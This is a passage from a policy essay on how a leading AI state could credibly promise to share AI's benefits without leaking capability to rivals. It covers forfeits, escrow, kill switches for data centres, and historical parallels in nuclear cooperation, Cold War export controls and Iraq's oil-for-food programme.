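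| Leakage rate | k = 0.1, c = 0.1 | k = 10, c = 0.1 | k = 0.1, c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 2.5 | 52 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 12.7 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 4.0 |

When the leader has almost nothing else to lose by defaulting (k = 0.1), leakage raises the pledge from 1 with no leakage to 3.7 at a rate of 20 per cent. More than half of that increase comes from the first 2 per cent, and the pledge can never exceed m/D, which is 4. So even where the recipient needs some capability to enforce the promise, a small amount may be nearly as effective as a large one.

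When the leader has much more to lose (k = 10), leakage shrinks the pledge, as it did in the previous section. The two effects balance at k = mc/D, which is 0.4 here.

The last column is for a leader so enriched by AI that it hardly notices what it gives. The balance point falls to 0.04, and harmless goods do best again, even though k is still only 0.1. A small concern for reputation is enough to hold this leader to a pledge of 10. But if k also fell tenfold, to 0.01, the harmless pledge would fall back to 1 and leakage would help again. The case against giving only goods is therefore strongest when the leader no longer needs anything from others.

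In this version, leverage depends on the kind of gift but not on its size. If leverage grew with the total capability leaked, at n per unit, the largest pledge would be k/(c + L(D − n)), provided the denominator stayed positive. Leakage would then raise the largest pledge only if n were greater than D, meaning that each unit leaked hurt a defaulting leader more than it reduced the leader's security. Ideally, a recipient would hold something that hurts a leader that defaults but is of little use against one that keeps its promise.

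### Forfeits, advance payments and small steps

Anything that raises k makes a harmless pledge more credible without any leakage. Patell and Guest (2026) look for such devices in *Demonstrating Restraint*, but for a different promise. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their survival. That promise is probably harder to make credible than a promise to share, because a state that breaks it may gain dominance, whereas a leader that stops sharing avoids only the cost of the goods and any security loss they bring.

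Their main difficulty, which they call the power-shift problem, resembles Justen's worry about commitments late in the race. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has since made far stronger, and that country's government may also change. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival refrains from a preventive war only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no more than the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from domination. If domination would be ten times as bad for the rival as war, that chance must be no more than 10 per cent.

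An expensive gesture doesn't make a promise credible, because a state that plans to break its word has even more to gain from being believed and will make the gesture too. A forfeit works better because the state loses it only by defaulting. Patell and Guest find that an aggressive state will hold back only if the forfeit is at least as large as its gain from dominance. For a sharing pledge, the forfeit has to cover only what the leader would save by ending the sharing. In the illustration with k = 0.1, c = 0.1 and no leakage, a forfeit of 9.9 would raise the largest credible pledge from 1 to 100.

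An escrow, in which a third party holds the leader's assets, could provide the forfeit. Patell and Guest raise three difficulties:

- **Timing.** If the leader gets its deposit back after ten years, it can wait ten years and then default. They suggest housing a large number of the leader's chips in a country it does not control. The leader could use them remotely for as long as it kept its word, and the host could seize or destroy them if it didn't.
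- **Size.** A deposit large enough to matter later may be politically impossible now. It could grow with the leader's economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make abundant, such as historical artefacts.
- **Theft.** A dominant leader might take the deposit back by force. If the holder could destroy it at the first sign of an attack, the leader would have to strike the holder and its other target at the same time.

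Chips seem a better deposit than money. They would be one source of the leader's new wealth, so they would keep more of their value to the leader, provided it kept replacing old ones. But if the recipient held the chips and could run them after a forfeit, seizing them would give it a great deal of capability. A neutral host, or a mechanism that can only destroy the chips, avoids this.

Patell and Guest also consider removing the leader's options, for example by building AI systems that cannot or will not help to attack other countries. Rivals would have to verify both how those systems behave and that the leader has no secret ones. An AI that refuses to design weapons might still make discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor without the restriction. Even a perfect guarantee against attack would do little to make a sharing pledge credible, because the leader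 could still cancel a shipment.

An automatic penalty suits a sharing pledge better. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint of serious non-compliance started a countdown, and United Nations sanctions returned at the end of it unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A missed delivery of medicine could start a similar countdown. A missed delivery would also be fairly easy to prove, whereas the parties might argue for a long time about whether an AI system had broken a rule.

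The leader could instead hand over assets in advance, such as a stockpile of drugs, power stations or shares in its AI companies. It can't default on what it has already delivered, although it might later confiscate shares that exist under its own law. But the leader must then trust the recipient, which could keep the assets and go on racing. The leader also can't deliver a medicine that its AI has not yet designed. During the race it can give only present wealth, which may be a small part of what it is promising.

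Exchange in small steps limits what either side can lose at once, but it does not help if the leader will soon stop needing what it receives. Suppose a yearly shipment costs the leader 4 units. As the leader's advantage grows, the value it gets from the recipient's restraint falls from 10 units in the first year to 6 in the second and 3 in the third. The leader stops shipping in the third year, and dividing each shipment into twelve monthly ones changes little. Small steps work better when the recipient supplies something of lasting value, such as the continued cooperation on export controls and safety rules that O'Keefe proposes.

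These devices need not be perfect. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would abuse one, so modest reassurance may be enough. The reassurance may also need to last only until the rival catches up, but a recipient of goods alone has less reason to expect to catch up.

### Spreading capability on purpose

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends giving up the lead itself. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would make a deal in 2029, delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, he and his co-authors put the chance of something like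 the plan happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

Kokotajlo explains that, even with openness, if the deal broke down after some years, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute, and so would go faster. Plan A therefore makes the new data centres easy to destroy. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's without bloodshed. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

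Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the plan, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China would accept because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. By the same logic, the United States would have less reason to agree. The two countries would also have to keep maintaining the tie. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the American economy would be nine times larger after ten years. The two countries would therefore raise the limit on AI capability together and confine AI-driven growth to zones that both could monitor.

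Other countries would get access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Alexander says this sharing isn't strictly necessary, since those countries can do little with AI on their own, and calls it "a nice gesture". They would be in much the same position as a recipient of goods alone, dependent on the goodwill of the two powers that can punish each other.

Critics doubt that mutual vulnerability would be stable. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a blog post, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. Its author adds in the comments that a government might use the threat for other purposes. For example, China could gain from destroying both sides' AI chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether a rival had begun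 a dangerous AI project. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, warns that exposed data centres could invite seizure, or hasty destruction during a false alarm, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a first strike. A reply to the blog post from the plan's side says that even a loosely structured arrangement would significantly improve on the present situation.

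A leader could adopt the kill switches without publishing its research. It would promise medicines, keep its know-how, and let the recipient disable some of the leader's data centres if deliveries stopped, much as in Patell and Guest's proposal to house chips abroad. The recipient would gain leverage without being able to build or run any AI. It could also use the switch for extortion, so the leader would want to expose only as much compute as the remaining deliveries were worth. The recipient's threats would be more credible if it could disable a few buildings at a time, because a threat to destroy everything over one late shipment is hard to believe. The recipient would also need to know that the leader had not built enough compute elsewhere to withstand the loss easily, and checking this would take much of the inspection that Plan A requires.

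## Case histories: sharing nuclear energy without sharing the bomb

When the Second World War ended, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, and other countries wanted the electricity, medical treatments and research that the same physics could make possible. For eighty years, governments have tried to share those benefits without helping more countries get the bomb.

A bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a bomb-maker must raise the proportion in an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a working reactor, and a reprocessing plant extracts it. Civilian programmes also use both kinds of plant, because most power reactors run on lightly enriched uranium and some countries recycle plutonium as fuel. Electricity is a consumption benefit, enrichment and reprocessing are capability, and a reactor lies somewhere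 in between.

### The line drawn in 1946

In March 1946 the State Department published *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The board of consultants that wrote it, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wanted an international agency to have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities and to leave the safe ones to nations and companies. The board called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of three problems: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, or making these into a weapon. By this definition, even uranium mining was dangerous. Activities were safe if, with minimal supervision, they could not physically contribute to a weapon, whatever their operators intended.

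The clearest safe case was the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science, which the board saw no reason to limit. Small research reactors were the next safest, and large power reactors were a more marginal case. Both kinds of reactor were to run on "denatured" fuel, in which the explosive material is mixed with another isotope of the same element, which ordinary chemistry can't remove. The fuel would still work in a reactor but would not readily explode. The board thought a country that seized the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

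*Time* magazine called denaturing the heart and soul of the plan. Twelve days after publication, the State Department released a correction by twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer. They wrote that the board had never claimed denaturing was enough by itself, and that it was not. Some denaturants would only weaken a bomb. A country could also build a plant to reverse the denaturing and process enough material for a significant number of bombs in one to three years, or in months if the plant already existed. The scientists therefore advised against counting on even one year's warning without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed.

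So the safety of the fuel depended on what else the recipient owned, as the leakage rate does in general.

The board also recognized that safe reactors needed dangerous ones to make their fuel. It estimated that the agency's own plants would have to generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from the safe reactors, so roughly half of all atomic power would stay under the monopoly. It expected the line between safe and dangerous to move as technology changed. It also acknowledged that sharing any part of America's knowledge could speed up a rival's weapons programme.

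The plan never took effect. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations, but Baruch changed its terms, and the Soviet Union rejected the revised plan.

### A reactor for peaceful purposes

By the end of 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested nuclear bombs, so secrecy no longer protected an American monopoly. That December President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme under which the United States would share civilian nuclear technology and an international agency would promote its peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. The United States supplied dozens of countries with research reactors, fuel and training in return for promises of peaceful use. Atoms for Peace relied on these promises and, increasingly, on inspection, whereas the board of 1946 had looked for activities that could not contribute to a weapon.

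India's case showed that a promise of peaceful use offered little protection on its own. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, known as CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not provide for international inspection. The reactor ran on natural uranium and produced plutonium well suited to weapons, so the board of 1946 would have classed it as dangerous. India extracted the plutonium in its own plant and set off a nuclear device in May 1974. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its promise.

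By then most countries had joined a broader bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection, and in return they kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. In Stafford and Trager's model, this is an exchange of knowledge for restraint. India never signed. Even a government that did sign can come close to having a bomb without breaking the rules, because the treaty lets members build enrichment and reprocessing plants as long as inspectors can check them.

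### Selling the fuel and keeping the fuel plants

After India's test, the main suppliers went on selling power reactors and fuel but tried to hold back the plants that make or recycle the fuel. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) recounts how the United States intervened in the 1970s against proposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. In each case it stopped the sale, at least in part, or obtained stricter safeguards. From 1978 the United States limited its nuclear exports to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection, and the other main suppliers adopted the same rule in 1992.

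This policy works best with light-water reactors, the most common type, because they need enriched fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for such reactors. Most of the others depended on suppliers that could stop selling to them. Russia has gone further by supplying fuel and taking it back after use, so the customer gets the electricity but does not keep the plutonium.

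Suppliers used this dependence as leverage. Taiwan imported over 80 per cent of its energy in the 1970s and expected nuclear plants to produce half of its electricity. At a 1977 meeting, most of the Taiwanese officials present said they had to accept American demands about their nuclear programme because the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat just after the oil crisis of 1973. Both gave up secret weapons programmes in the late 1970s. Sweden had hoped to make bomb material as a by-product of its power programme, but found that cheap American fuel made economic sense and came with inspections that made it harder to build a bomb.

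Miller concedes that these were easy cases. All three countries were friendly with the United States, and Taiwan and South Korea also feared losing American military protection. A rival would probably try harder to avoid such dependence.

The cases are still relevant to whether a leader keeps its word. A supplier that uses fuel to discourage a weapons programme loses that influence once it stops deliveries, so it has a continuing reason to deliver. This reason lasts as long as the recipient could do something the supplier dislikes, even if the recipient could not hurt the supplier. A country with reactors and trained engineers keeps that option for decades. A country that receives medicine but closed its AI laboratories long ago might have no comparable option.

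Suppliers disagree about how strict to be. The United States persuaded the United Arab Emirates in 2009, and later Taiwan, to renounce making nuclear fuel. Cleary calls these terms the "Gold Standard" in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*. Miller advises against insisting on them, because customers can turn to Russia, which doesn't ask for such a promise, and the United States then loses its influence as well as the sale. A leader in AI with no serious competitor would have less to worry about losing customers this way.

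### Whether civilian help leads to weapons

Four sets of statistical studies have tried to measure how much of this sharing ended in weapons, and they disagree partly because they count different kinds of help.

The most direct transfers had the clearest effect. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied sensitive assistance, meaning transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, weapon designs and bomb material. Three of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000 (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received such help. Israel had only a small research reactor in 1958. France then built it a larger reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and trained its scientists, and Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for similar help, got none, and never built a bomb. In a statistical analysis of all countries,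 Kroenig found that recipients of sensitive assistance were more likely to acquire weapons.

The suppliers in these cases often wanted the recipient to become stronger. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig finds that states tend to give sensitive help when it would constrain an enemy and withhold it when it would threaten themselves. His figures therefore show what happens when a supplier means to share power, and provide little evidence about leakage from help that was meant to be harmless.

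These cases show how badly a supplier can misjudge the future. The Soviet Union gave China components for enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1958 to 1960, partly because it feared an American attack on China. China tested a weapon in 1964, and in 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their common border. China later supplied Pakistan, and Pakistan supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. By Gowa's reasoning, a state can make an ally richer as long as the ally stays on its side, but the Soviet Union could not take the know-how back when China left the alliance, or control who received it next.

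Ordinary civilian help is the more relevant test for a sharing pledge. Matthew Fuhrmann collected data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. His *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that even training scientists or supplying a research or power reactor made a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist. His book *Atomic Assistance* (2012) separated the agreements by type and found the link for those on nuclear power as well. Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found a similar link for IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel.

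Miller objects that an agreement is a poor measure of a power programme. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller instead counted a country as having an energy programme only if it had a power reactor running or under construction. By this definition, 28 countries had energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 without ever pursuing weapons. Seventeen countries have pursued weapons since 1954, and only five of them had an energy programme first. Of those five, only Argentina had a working power reactor before it began pursuing weapons.

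| Miller's measure | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of starting a weapons programme, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a weapon | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of pursuing weapons in which the US imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

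The first row seems to support Fuhrmann, but it rests on very few events. The percentages imply that about four countries started weapons programmes with an energy programme and eleven did so without one. Richer and more industrial countries are also more likely to build reactors and to be able to build bombs. After allowing for income and industrial capacity, Miller estimated that an energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by 40 per cent, an effect he could not distinguish from zero. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. The estimated effect of an energy programme was negative in seven of his nine main models. With so few cases, these results can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but they count against a large one.

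Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but thinks politics cancels this advantage, because a power programme draws the attention of foreign intelligence services and gives the country a fuel supply it could lose. The table is consistent with both effects. A state that wants a bomb may do better to hide small centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, than to build a conspicuous power station.

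Both sides may be right about what they counted. A power station is large, visible and dependent on foreign fuel, while training leaves behind know-how that nobody can take back. Miller deliberately leaves out research reactors like India's, so his result doesn't show that they are safe to share. He also suggests that political pressures restrain power programmes more than smaller kinds of cooperation. For a leader deciding what to share, this would mean that a larger gift can be safer than a smaller one if the recipient has to keep coming back for supplies.

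Counting only finished weapons also understates leakage. Miller cites data on 21 countries that built enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring a bomb, 15 of which had energy programmes. Some could make a weapon at fairly short notice, and there is evidence that this helps them in bargaining. Close attention makes it harder for a recipient to cheat unseen, but nearly half of the American assessments of countries with energy programmes exaggerated their progress towards a weapon. A leader that made the same mistake could cut off a recipient that had come no closer to a weapon.

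### Fuel oil and reactors for North Korea

The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea came closer to the kind of gift a cautious leader would choose. North Korea had secretly built a reactor suited to producing plutonium, and by 1992 the IAEA thought the country probably had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Under the agreement, North Korea froze the reactor, a reprocessing plant and the construction of two larger reactors. In exchange, an international consortium led by the United States would build two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003 and supply up to 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was finished.

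Heavy fuel oil is the thick residue left after a refinery removes petrol and diesel. Power stations and industrial boilers can burn it, but tanks, lorries and aircraft can't. Officially, it replaced the electricity North Korea gave up by freezing its reactors, although Miller notes that satellite images from the early 2000s showed no power lines connected to them. The new reactors carried more risk than the oil. Their fuel would have contained plutonium that could be used in weapons, but North Korea would have had to reprocess the fuel first and would have depended on foreign suppliers to replace it.

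In 1995 North Korea diverted part of the first oil shipment to its steel industry, and the consortium then installed meters at the plants that were supposed to burn the oil. In 1999 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, found that power cuts had interrupted the meters and that nobody monitored the oil in storage or on its way to the plants. American officials nevertheless believed that North Korea was using most of the oil for heating and electricity, as agreed.

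Better meters would not have shown how much the oil helped the army. If a power station burned donated oil in place of North Korean coal, arms factories could use that coal, even though a meter at the station would have shown perfect compliance. If the station would otherwise have stood idle, the oil freed much less for military use. Supplying a fuel that tanks can't burn limits direct military use, but it doesn't stop the recipient from giving the army the resources that the fuel frees up.

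A dispute over uranium enrichment, not oil, ended the agreement. In October 2002 American officials announced that North Korea had a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to the bomb that the freeze on plutonium did not physically block. By Kroenig's account, North Korea was one of three countries that received sensitive technology from Pakistan between 1987 and 2002. The consortium suspended oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Work on the first light-water reactor, begun only in 2002, stopped the following year. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

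The oil was of little use for building a bomb, but the bargain still failed. Restricting what North Korea received under the deal could not stop it from getting the means to build a bomb elsewhere. A pledge to share AI's benefits would face the same danger if a recipient could accept medicines from the AI leader while stealing model weights or buying chips from a third country.

The episode also complicates the argument that a recipient needs leverage. North Korea had plenty, because it had frozen its plutonium plants without dismantling them and kept its spent fuel in the country. Since it could resume production at any time, the United States had a reason to keep paying, and the plutonium freeze lasted eight years. The oil arrived, though often late, while the reactors, which were far more expensive and carried more risk, fell years behind schedule. But the same plants and fuel let North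 Korea move quickly towards a bomb once the deal collapsed. Had it given them up at the start, the United States could have supplied it more safely, but could also have abandoned it more easily.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, offer a way to compare nuclear technology with AI. They ask why states agree to limit some weapons that have civilian counterparts but not others. Their account depends on distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and integration, which is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. An agreement needs close inspection if the uses are hard to tell apart, but close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is widely used.

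"Dual Use Deception" rates 24 technologies on how easily their military uses can be distinguished from civilian ones and how closely they are tied to other military and civilian activities, then compares the ratings with the history of arms control. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear technology is also isolated from most other activities. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but the inspectors would have learned little there about the West German army. States could therefore accept the intrusive inspections that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires.

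The United States and the Soviet Union tried repeatedly from 1978 to limit anti-satellite weapons, but the talks failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so each side needed a close look at the other's spacecraft. By then satellites also served ordinary military forces and many industries, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the disclosures needed for inspection could be an unacceptable risk. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose peaceful and military uses are hard to tell apart. They expect AI to fall into it, since the purpose of an AI system may be visible only in its inner workings and AI is spreading through both armies and economies.

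That forecast goes beyond their evidence. They excluded from their data any technology that only enables or improves other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. They say that most of the excluded technologies would have been hard to distinguish and widely used, but that states had little to gain from limiting them. The two governments in an AI race might have much more to gain. Still, their reasoning about inspection does not depend on the sample, and it describes a real difficulty for any leader that gives a rival general-purpose models or computing power and hopes to check how the rival uses them.

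Nuclear suppliers had physical advantages that an AI leader would partly lack. Reactor fuel is scarce, inspectors can weigh it, and reactors use it up, so a supplier can cut off a country by refusing the next load. A country that already has a model's weights can keep using them indefinitely. Governments already control exports of advanced chips, which are a closer match for enriched uranium, but chips keep working for years without resupply. The nearest equivalent to Russia's practice of taking back spent fuel is to host the model, so that the weights stay with the owner. Customers could still use a hosted model's outputs to train their own model, a technique called distillation, while buying a reactor's electricity doesn't help a country learn to build one.

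Finished goods largely avoid the dead zone. Inspectors can identify a crate of antibiotics without seeing inside the recipient's army. Such goods resemble the radioactive tracers that the board was willing to release without limits in 1946. But countries also wanted their own reactors, partly to depend less on imported energy, and suppliers that had begun with research and medicine were soon exporting the means to make plutonium. A recipient of AI-designed medicines may likewise ask for the model that designs them, which may also be able to design poisons.

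## Case histories: sharing goods and medicines without the means to make them

A government that wants to share products but not the ability to make them must first decide which products are harmless. Western governments drew up lists to do this during 44 years of trade with the Soviet bloc, and the United Nations did the same in Iraq from 1996 to 2003. Medicines raise a further difficulty, because a skilled recipient may learn from even a harmless product how to make more of it.

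### Cobalt and butter

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in January 1950 with the United States and six West European countries as members. It was not based on a treaty, met in secret and made decisions unanimously. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) describes CoCom's separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered goods that also had civilian uses, such as jet engines and computers.

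They disagreed about whether the industrial list should deny the Soviet bloc only goods that directly strengthened its armed forces, or hold back the whole economy on which those forces depended. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, calls the broader aim economic warfare. His account suggests that it is hard to limit because imports free up resources for other uses, so few goods are irrelevant to war. In both world wars, attempts to block only war materials ended in an embargo on almost everything.

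The early American lists reflected both aims. Mastanduno (1988), in *Trade as a strategic weapon*, counts 167 items of direct military use or advanced technology on one list in early 1950, and about 300 of general industrial importance on another. The United States struggled to persuade its allies to ban exports of the second group until the Korean War alarmed them. CoCom's embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 270 two years later.

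In May 1954 the American official in charge of policy on trade with the Soviet bloc explained it to Congress in the Foreign Operations Administration's *East-West Trade Trends*. He conceded that even bicycles and typewriters help an adversary by strengthening its economy, but he rejected a total ban because the West also gained from trade. Goods were strategic if they would contribute significantly to the bloc's ability to make war. He thought few people would have trouble classifying cobalt, a metal used in jet engines, as strategic and butter as non-strategic. For goods in between, two equally competent experts might disagree, and the answer could change with the destination or the bloc's shortages.

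In *Consequences of a Relaxation of Non-Communist Controls on Trade* (1954), American intelligence agencies had just tried to estimate how much the bloc would gain if the West loosened its controls. They assumed that the West would lift controls on everything except arms, nuclear materials, certain ships and a short list of advanced machines and scarce materials. The bloc would then import $500 million to $1 billion more a year. Buying these goods openly cost it less than making or smuggling them, so it would save $300 million to $600 million a year, or a quarter to a half of 1 per cent of its national product. The agencies expected the gain in military strength to be small.

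These figures allow a rough estimate of leakage. The bloc was spending about $1.60 to obtain what a dollar would buy in the West, so each extra dollar of imports would have saved it about 60 cents. If it had put a sixth of that saving into arms (an invented share), the leakage rate would have been 10 per cent. A gift of the same goods would have saved it the whole $1.60, and the leakage rate would have been about 27 per cent at the same share. Both calculations assume that the bloc would have obtained the goods in any case.

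Three senior military intelligence officers dissented from the estimate. They agreed the gain would probably be small in quantity, but thought particular imports could significantly improve the quality of the bloc's forces. A small average gain from imports doesn't rule out a large gain from a single good that removes a bottleneck.

Britain wanted a much shorter list of export controls. In *President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Churchill*, Eisenhower replied in March 1954 that controls must still cover goods of high military potential if the Soviet bloc had a serious shortage of them that it could not soon overcome, even if civilians used them widely. Later that month, according to Hansard (1954), ministers from Britain, France and the United States agreed to control goods that added "directly and significantly" to military capability and to relax controls on much of the rest. That August,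 by Mastanduno's count, CoCom cut its three industrial lists from 474 items to 252.

The British soon wanted to relax the controls further. According to a memorandum in the CIA's files, *British Considerations of the Reduction of East-West Trade Controls* (1955), defence officials told American visitors that the lists dated from plans for a long war of attrition. The officials expected a war with hydrogen bombs to end before Soviet industry could affect it, so they saw little point in restricting goods that merely helped that industry. When the Americans asked about another limited war like Korea, the British answered that the Soviet bloc already had plenty of conventional weapons and that the controls had had almost no effect on its military capacity. The choice of which goods to restrict therefore depended on a forecast of the next war, and an AI leader would find such a forecast at least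 as hard to make.

Butter caused little dispute, partly because the Soviet government had never been keen to buy it. The Foreign Operations Administration described a Soviet policy of importing machinery that would reduce the need for later imports, and putting meat, textiles and household goods last. This was an adversary's description, but the intelligence estimate also found that the bloc had until recently made little effort to import consumer goods. A rival with similar priorities might place little value on the gifts that are safest to give, and so concede little in return.

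### Selling the product and keeping the method

By the 1970s American officials worried more about the skill of making products than about the products themselves. A panel of industrialists and officials studied aircraft, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors for the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), which ranked 17 ways technology moves between countries. Building a complete factory for the buyer came first, followed by licences with extensive teaching and joint ventures. Selling a product without detailed operating or maintenance information came near the bottom, close to trade exhibits.

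The panel reasoned that know-how is a mass of detail that people learn slowly and seldom pass on by accident. Taking a product apart rarely reveals how to design and manufacture the current version. A government could therefore judge a finished product more by what it can do than by how the buyer says it will be used. Know-how needed much tighter control because nobody can take it back once it has been shared.

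Many of the panel's members worked for companies that wanted to sell products abroad, so they had an interest in finding product sales harmless. Soviet experience partly supports their view. Engineers in the Soviet bloc copied the IBM System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964, with the help of its manuals and software. The copies were useful, but they reached production only in the early 1970s, after IBM had introduced the System/360's successor, so the bloc remained behind.

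The panel made an exception for what it called keystone equipment, meaning machines that complete a production line. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian state company sold the Soviet Union milling machines and controllers that could shape quieter submarine propellers. CoCom's rules forbade the sale, but the sellers described the machines as simpler models. Soviet submarines were already getting quieter, so the sale's effect is disputed. A machine tool is also a finished product, so a leader that promised to share "goods" would need to say whether that included equipment for making other goods.

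CoCom blocked few of the sales that governments submitted to it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, CoCom rejected 31 of 1,087 requests for exceptions in 1977, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. The rejection rate leaves out sales that companies never proposed and sales they made in secret.

### Screening Iraq's imports

The UN's oil-for-food programme came closer to transferring only consumption goods. The Security Council had banned most trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. From December 1996 Iraq could sell oil, but the money went into a UN-controlled account, and Iraq could spend its share only on food, medicine and other civilian needs. *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), by Paul Volcker's Independent Inquiry Committee, put total oil sales at $64 billion. About $37 billion of this paid for goods and other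 help for Iraqis, and the rest went mainly to victims of the invasion.

A committee of all fifteen Security Council members reviewed the contracts and could approve one only if no member objected. For the first three years it reviewed every purchase. It later let UN staff approve some kinds of goods, but still had to approve "dual-use" goods, which are civilian goods with a possible military use. Any member could delay a contract indefinitely, as MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* explains. The United States placed most of the holds. By the middle of 2002, goods worth more than $5 billion were waiting for approval, many of them for electricity, water and telephones.

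Some of the caution was hard to defend. In early 2001 the United States was holding up childhood vaccines for fear that Iraq could use them in work on biological weapons, and it relented after protests. Water pumps and generators were a harder case, because they can serve a weapons plant but a hospital without clean water or power can't do much with medicine. The UN Secretary-General warned in early 1998 that failing infrastructure was making the humanitarian goods less useful, and the programme soon expanded to include repairs.

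Nobody has a reliable figure for how many people the delays harmed. A 1999 survey suggested that child mortality had more than doubled under sanctions, and campaigners used it to estimate half a million deaths. Surveys after 2003 found no such rise, and researchers concluded in 2017 that the Iraqi government had manipulated the 1999 survey. Volcker's inquiry found that the programme had maintained minimal standards of nutrition and health, but there could still have been a good deal of avoidable illness.

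In May 2002 the Security Council adopted a 332-page Goods Review List, and anything not on the list no longer needed the committee's approval. UN staff had ten days to evaluate an application before weapons inspectors checked it against the list. A report by the UN Security Council (2003) described the change as easing the flow of humanitarian supplies while strengthening control over dual-use items. The new system was in use for less than a year before the American-led invasion of March 2003.

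A list of goods could not stop the Iraqi government from making money on the purchases. The agreement with the UN let Iraq choose its own suppliers for most of the country. Officials asked a wheat supplier to raise its price and secretly pay the extra back to the government, so the bribe came out of the UN's account. CBS News reported that the inquiry estimated the government made $1.8 billion from illicit payments on all contracts, including more than $1.5 billion from humanitarian ones.

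That is just under 5 per cent of the roughly $32 billion spent on central and southern Iraq, where the government did the buying. It is an imperfect measure of leakage, because the government did not spend all of the diverted money on arms and the figure leaves out whatever the imports saved the Iraqi budget. A leader that bought and shipped the goods itself would remove this opportunity for kickbacks, though officials could still resell what arrived.

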